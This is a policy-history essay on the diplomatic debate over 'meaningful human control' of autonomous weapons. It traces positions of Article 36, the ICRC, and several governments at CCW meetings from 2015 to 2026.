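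Horowitz and Scharre (2015), two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published the most careful version of the complaint a month before the meeting. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They argued that it would at best move the debate to what "meaningful" means, and at worst lead governments to write an undefined term into international policy and make bad choices because of it.

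Horowitz and Scharre found that supporters of the phrase disagreed about its legal role. Some treated meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with existing law. Others wanted it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon that could comply with every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between these views, but they asked supporters of a separate requirement what problem it would solve. They identified three possibilities: gaps in legal accountability, loss of moral responsibility, and weapons that operate lawfully until they malfunction and then hit many wrong targets. On accountability, they cited an American Patriot air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing the pilots.

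Horowitz and Scharre also insisted that a definition must fit the way people already fight. In 2014 the robot arms control committee had proposed that a commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting their rules of engagement, deciding when to turn them on, and supervising them so that they can be turned off.

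From such examples the two authors derived their own standard:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- The designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have the right training.

Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's 2013 demand for "adequate" information over the committee's demand for "full" awareness, so the gap between critics and campaigners was smaller than the exchanges in Geneva suggest. But their standard also leaves someone to decide how much information is enough. They started from accepted practice, so accepted practice was bound to meet their standard, whereas Article 36 had deliberately left open whether some weapons already in service fail the test. Horowitz and Scharre also required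 an informed decision about "the use of weapons", without saying whether one decision may cover several attacks.

Boillot treated the complaint of vagueness as a reason for more work. Article 36 argued that governments that found the concept unclear should push for focused sessions on it, including sessions on how they keep control of existing weapons. This had some effect by the last day. France listed meaningful human control among the subjects for further debate, and Austria, Greece, Mexico and the Netherlands also wanted to discuss it. The ICRC suggested that future work focus on how to ensure that "meaningful, adequate, and effective" control remains.

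A year later, Article 36 added that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would each be just as vague until states described the control they required. The group still preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" varies with context. It thought "effective" and "sufficient" directed attention to outcomes, while "meaningful" suggested something human rather than technical or bureaucratic. The group also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" because no state had invented it.

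This shows that a better adjective would not have settled the matter. It answers India less well, which had asked about the concept's purpose and implications. Boillot wanted states to accept the requirement first and define it afterwards, and a government could reasonably hesitate to accept an obligation without knowing its extent. Article 36 gave a weaker reply in the session on characteristics, where it suggested that whether a state finds the concept useful "probably depends on whether you want to develop fully autonomous weapons or not". Pakistan wanted to ban them, and France said that it had no plans for autonomous weapons that open fire, yet both objected to the phrase.

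### Weapons reviews as the alternative

Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States all recommended weapons reviews on the first day. Many states had already seen reviews as a fruitful subject in 2014, according to Just Security. Reviews suited governments that doubted the need for a treaty, because parties to Additional Protocol I were already obliged to conduct them, each state would review its own weapons, and nobody had to agree first on what an autonomous weapon was. Britain described the review as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". The United States wanted the parties to agree in November 2015 on a document, perhaps a set of best practices, describing a review process for all weapons. It called this an interim step that would neither endorse autonomous weapons nor replace further talks.

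Nash answered in the law session that compliance was low, transparency lacking and interpretation inconsistent. He also asked what ensures that forces keep to a weapon's normal, intended use if the reviewer assesses only that use and leaves individual attacks to others. A state might approve a weapon as purely defensive and later use it differently. One recommendation in the session was a "legal pause", during which states would develop autonomous weapons before deciding on new law. Nash doubted that this was a pause. In Article 36's experience, governments that opposed earlier prohibitions had often argued that weapons they already possessed must be legal because nobody had banned them.

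The group expanded these objections into a briefing paper for the next meeting. Article 36 (2016) reported that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that only six had outlined theirs in the talks. A state need not publish the result of a review or even disclose that one took place. Only states considering a weapon would review it, so the countries where others might use it would have no say. Review teams are usually small and consist mostly of lawyers, who might not understand a highly complex system. The group also knew of no good evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon.

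Better practice could remedy several of these faults, and there were efforts to improve it. In September 2015 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, held an expert seminar where states could compare how they reviewed weapons with automated or autonomous features. Article 36 supported such work but wanted it to cover all weapons and to be kept separate from the talks on autonomy.

Article 36's more serious objection was that reviewers had no standard to apply, since no rule states what kind or level of human control the law requires. This is in tension with the group's claim that IHL already requires human judgement over every attack, because a reviewer could test a weapon against that requirement. But two reviewers could both accept the requirement, disagree about how large an attack may be, and reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon. Article 36 added that autonomy might gradually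 broaden the concept of an attack, on which the review relies. More reviews would not produce a common limit without an international agreement.

The ICRC reached a similar conclusion without calling for a ban. Kathleen Lawand, its speaker on the law panel, encouraged every state to conduct reviews but thought there were too many issues to leave to reviews alone, and warned of inconsistent results. In its closing statement, the ICRC said that national reviews were no substitute for considering policy options internationally. In November, as Article 36 reported, it urged the annual meeting to seek agreement on how much autonomy a weapon may have in selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC thought reviews could help to identify the limits if states shared how they had satisfied themselves that existing weapons with some autonomy were lawful. In practice, states had mostly offered to share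 their review procedures, which reveal much less than the results.

Some governments were sceptical too. India asked why the parties were discussing autonomous weapons at all if national reviews could deal with them, and when gradual upgrades to an existing weapon would require a new review. China asked why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention when the duty to review weapons already existed. The states that negotiated those treaties evidently thought that some decisions about weapons should not be left to each state separately.

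### The chair's report

Biontino read out parts of his draft report during the week and presented it on the last afternoon. India, Cuba, the United States and others commented, but the meeting did not adopt the text. The mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), again made the report the chair's own responsibility, so it committed no state to meaningful human control.

According to Wareham, before the final exchange of views the chair spoke of "widespread" calls to focus on transparency and said that "many" were interested in weapons reviews. Governments could take both measures without agreeing on any limit. At least a dozen states wanted a Group of Governmental Experts, while Britain preferred another informal meeting and France wanted to renew the existing mandate. Biontino's report went to the annual meeting in November, where the parties would again need consensus to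 continue.

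## April 2016: the attempt to say what control requires, and what followed

For two years critics had told Article 36 that "meaningful human control" was too vague. The third meeting of experts opened in Geneva on 11 April 2016, again chaired by Biontino. Article 36 brought two papers on what such control consists of, one on weapons reviews and one on British policy.

### A grant and a place on the programme

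Moyes addressed the meeting on 12 April as an invited expert, so governments were now reacting to Article 36's account of control. Brehm had also been an invited expert a year earlier, but in a personal capacity, whereas Moyes's background paper carried the group's name.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, supported the work behind it with a grant to Arizona State University to develop the idea of meaningful human control in partnership with Article 36. The institute had organised an open letter by artificial intelligence researchers opposing autonomous weapons in 2015. Heather Roff, the university's researcher on the project, spoke to the delegates on 11 April. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) begins with what human control of any technology requires, then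 turns to weapons.

### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential to intervene in time; and accountability. Article 36's 2013 list already included information, a positive human action and accountability. Roff and Moyes added the quality of the technology and the chance to intervene.

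A machine is predictable if it responds in expected ways, and reliable if it seldom fails and does no unwanted harm when it fails. It is transparent if the people using it can find out what goals it is pursuing and within what constraints. Roff and Moyes wanted engineers to design for the practical user, "not for an ideal user in a lab". An explanation that only the manufacturer's engineers could follow would presumably not be enough.

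Commanders need three kinds of information. They need to know what outcome they want, including the harm they want to avoid. They need to know which objects the weapon's sensors will register as targets, intended or not, and how the weapon applies force, since a heavy warhead that scatters fragments endangers more bystanders than a single narrow projectile. They also need to know the place where it will be used. In Article 36's view, predictability depends mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, so a missile that behaves identically every time can still have unpredictable effects in a busy town. The group had earlier warned about large areas and long searches, but it now added that a wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

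The third element requires somebody to judge the situation and activate the weapon while the information is still fresh. If the weapon runs for a long time, somebody may also need to be able to stop it. The joint paper is more permissive here than Article 36 had been. Roff and Moyes allowed "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to days, and allowed another system or process to intervene where machines act faster than people. This makes room for missile defences, whose status Brehm had left unclear in 2013 when she demanded time to deliberate. It also means a machine may carry out part of "human" control, although a person must still start the process.

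Accountability begins with the commander and extends to the organisations that build the weapon, maintain it and supply the information. Roff and Moyes thought existing law could provide much of this accountability if lawyers treated the weapon as a tool rather than an agent. A commander's responsibility for crimes by subordinates already depends on having had "effective control" over them. Roff had also compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers can be guilty of dereliction of duty if they neglect to train them properly. Other writers expected an accountability gap, in which nobody could answer adequately for what the weapon did.

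The joint paper places these elements before, during and after the fighting. People who design weapons, buy them or train others to use them therefore share in the control, as the United States and Israel had maintained in 2015. But Roff and Moyes argued that someone must also control each attack, and that a general's order for a whole campaign does not meet this requirement.

### Vehicles over a growing area

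Article 36's test case was a group of fighting vehicles spread over an ever wider area. Article 36 thought an attack on them might be reasonable within bounds known to the commander, and asked at what point a legal assessment would become unreasonable as the commander's knowledge decreased.

The change hardly affects two of the elements: the missile is as reliable and transparent as before, and the same commander answers for using it. It does affect information and timing. Suppose that every ten square kilometres contains one civilian lorry that the sensors would register as a target. The commander should expect 0.2 such lorries if the weapon searches two square kilometres, or one for every five such attacks, and ten if it searches a hundred. The estimate also becomes less reliable with time, and a commander who has not seen most of the area may have no estimate at all.

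The elements require the commander to find out such things, but they do not specify whether 0.2 is low enough, how old the estimate may be, or how sure of it the commander must be. Article 36 said that each element has its own test of sufficiency and that a weapon's use would have to pass all of them, but it did not write the tests. It admitted that the elements do not immediately answer the question about the vehicles. Roff and Moyes called where to draw the line a political choice, which different governments would make according to their wider interests.

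Not giving a number is defensible, because any limit in square kilometres that suited the open sea would be far too generous in a city. Armed forces also apply the rule of proportionality without a number, but commanders have long experience of doing so, and nobody had comparable experience of judging a machine's two-day search. India and France had asked what the concept meant. They now had four subjects on which a government could produce evidence, such as a weapon's target profiles or its maximum search time, but they still could not tell which weapons would fall short of meaningful human control.

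### A definition that depends on control

Article 36 also proposed a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons systems that have elements of autonomy and operate "without the necessary forms of human control". Within the broad category of weapons with some autonomy, a subset would be unacceptable because of either their design or how people used them.

According to Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), which Nash delivered on 12 April, some delegations had complained the day before that autonomous weapons were hard to define, while many had affirmed that weapons should always be under human control. The proposed definition was attractive in practice because it would let delegations start from this point of agreement without having to settle where automation ends and autonomy begins.

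The obvious objection is that the definition assumes the weapons are impermissible. Nash said openly that accepting the principle of human control "necessarily leads to a prohibition" of lethal autonomous weapons, because Article 36 understood them to be weapons without the control they would need to be permissible. A ban on weapons defined as impermissible is true by definition, so it gives no government a reason to give up any particular missile. In his paper, Moyes described the group's phrase as a way to structure the debate and not as its conclusion. The two statements are consistent only because the definition leaves the hard question, what "necessary" means, for later.

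Lawyers do use definitions of this sort. Murder is, roughly, unlawful killing, and a law against murder is useful because other rules specify which killings are unlawful. Article 36's definition could work the same way once states had written rules specifying what control is necessary. If states adopted the definition but never wrote those rules, each government could conclude that its own weapons had all the necessary control.

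France also defined the weapon by its lack of human control, but took the idea to an extreme. It told the same meeting that a lethal autonomous weapon implies a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. This definition is so narrow that no existing weapon meets it, and hardly any commander would want one that did.

The definition also refers to how people use a weapon, which creates a further difficulty. A sensor-fused munition fired at a small field under observation may fall outside the definition, while a later model that searches a province may fall inside it. That suits a rule about conduct, which Article 36 had wanted since 2013, when it called for a positive obligation. It suits a ban on making or selling weapons much less well, because manufacturers and export officials cannot know how large an area a future commander will choose.

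The ICRC kept its neutral definition, based on critical functions. It saw an advantage in including weapons already in service, since states could examine what makes some of them acceptable before deciding what to restrict. This seems the better course for a first stage of talks, because a government can accept the definition without conceding anything about its arsenal, and states can then debate control using real cases.

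### How the ICRC and governments replied

The ICRC's method, however, was close to Article 36's. In March, the ICRC held a second expert meeting in Versoix, with representatives of 20 states. In a paper dated 11 April, the ICRC (2016) called human control "the overarching issue" in the debate. The paper listed considerations that others had suggested for working out what human control requires: predictability, reliability, human intervention in the weapon's development, deployment and use, knowledge of the weapon and its context, and accountability. Article 36's list was very similar but also included transparency.

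The ICRC said states could strengthen national weapons reviews, define the problematic weapons in order to limit them, or work out the parameters of human control and derive limits from those. It favoured the third option, along with better reviews, and thought the second and third might lead to the same result.

The ICRC did not endorse the whole formula. It divided control into three stages: developing the weapon, deciding to activate it, and the period when it selects and attacks targets. It asked whether control in the first two stages could make up for little or no control in the third. It said the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution require "a certain level of human control over attacks". But it left open, as an ethical question, whether a person must apply judgement to each individual attack or whether it is enough to program the weapon and decide to deploy it in a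 particular context, a question Article 36 believed the law had already answered.

The ICRC's examples were also harder than Article 36's vehicles because they already existed, so a government that accepted Article 36's elements would have had to address them immediately. Loitering munitions search wide areas for long periods. Encapsulated torpedoes lie still underwater for long periods and can then attack by themselves, and communication with anything underwater is difficult. Both weapons make the third element harder to satisfy, because the commander's information becomes outdated and, with the torpedo, there is little chance to intervene.

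The United States kept to its directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its delegation argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the system recommended. This is the person at the "fire" button from Article 36's second premise. Article 36 concluded that such a person lacks real control, while the Americans concluded that control is the wrong thing to ask for, so the disagreement here is largely about words. Nash answered that human judgement "implies at least a certain level of human control". That is true, since judgement achieves nothing if nobody can act on it. But it does not show that every attack needs a new judgement, and the two sides did disagree about that.

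The Dutch government had by then adopted "meaningful human control" as its own policy, but it did not fully agree with Article 36 about what the phrase required. The Dutch placed that control in what they called the wider loop, in which people choose the kind of target, plan the mission and decide to launch, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. Article 36 might well have accepted this for a short flight towards a known target, but for a long search the Dutch reading could permit what the group wanted to forbid.

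### The British promise again

Article 36 devoted a separate paper, *Human control and autonomous weapons*, to the policy of its home government, Britain. By then Britain had promised that its weapons would always be under human control and that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons. Article 36 took the first promise as some commitment to its own principle, but complained that Britain had never explained what would count as human control. It also considered Britain's idea of an autonomous weapon narrow and futuristic.

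The two faults make each other worse. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". A missile that searched a province for vehicles for two days would lack that capability, so it would count as automated and the second promise would not apply to it. The first promise would apply, but only if control meant more than a person setting the parameters in advance. Ministers and officials had suggested in 2013 and 2014 that this was enough for systems already in service.

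Article 36 added that Britain had given no substantive reason for its view that new law was unnecessary, and that it had taken the same line in the early stages of other efforts to regulate weapons. That record does not make Britain's view wrong. Britain could have given a better answer by citing its own practice in Afghanistan, where its rules of engagement required a person to monitor each Brimstone engagement until impact. If ministers had named this as their standard for human control, they would have supplied the kind of threshold that Article 36's papers lacked, but they would also have bound British forces to it in wars where it was less convenient.

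### What the parties agreed in 2016

Nash asked for a Group of Governmental Experts "towards a legally binding instrument". The April meeting recommended such a group to the review conference in December. Governments had agreed on the meeting's recommendations, unlike the chairs' reports of 2014 and 2015, so their wording is much better evidence of what governments would accept. The recommendations describe views on "appropriate human involvement" with regard to lethal force as critically important to further work, and they do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". "Involvement" is also a weaker requirement than "control", because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved without exercising control.

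On 16 December 2016 the review conference established the group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and told it to follow the April recommendations. Article 36 had the forum it wanted, but the mandate did not instruct the group to negotiate a treaty or include the phrase "meaningful human control".

### The wording after 2016

The guiding principles that the CCW parties endorsed in 2019 refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but not to meaningful human control. In 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules, including limits that would enable human judgement and control over a specific attack, a formula close to Article 36's but without the word "meaningful".

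*Rolling text*, the GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. In March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

The final report the group adopted in September characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do without human intervention, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. Article 36's proposal to define such a weapon by the absence of human control therefore did not prevail. The report requires control and human judgement, but according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that these references set no new legal standard.

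In November the review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the parties instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The same week, the ICRC urged states to act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".
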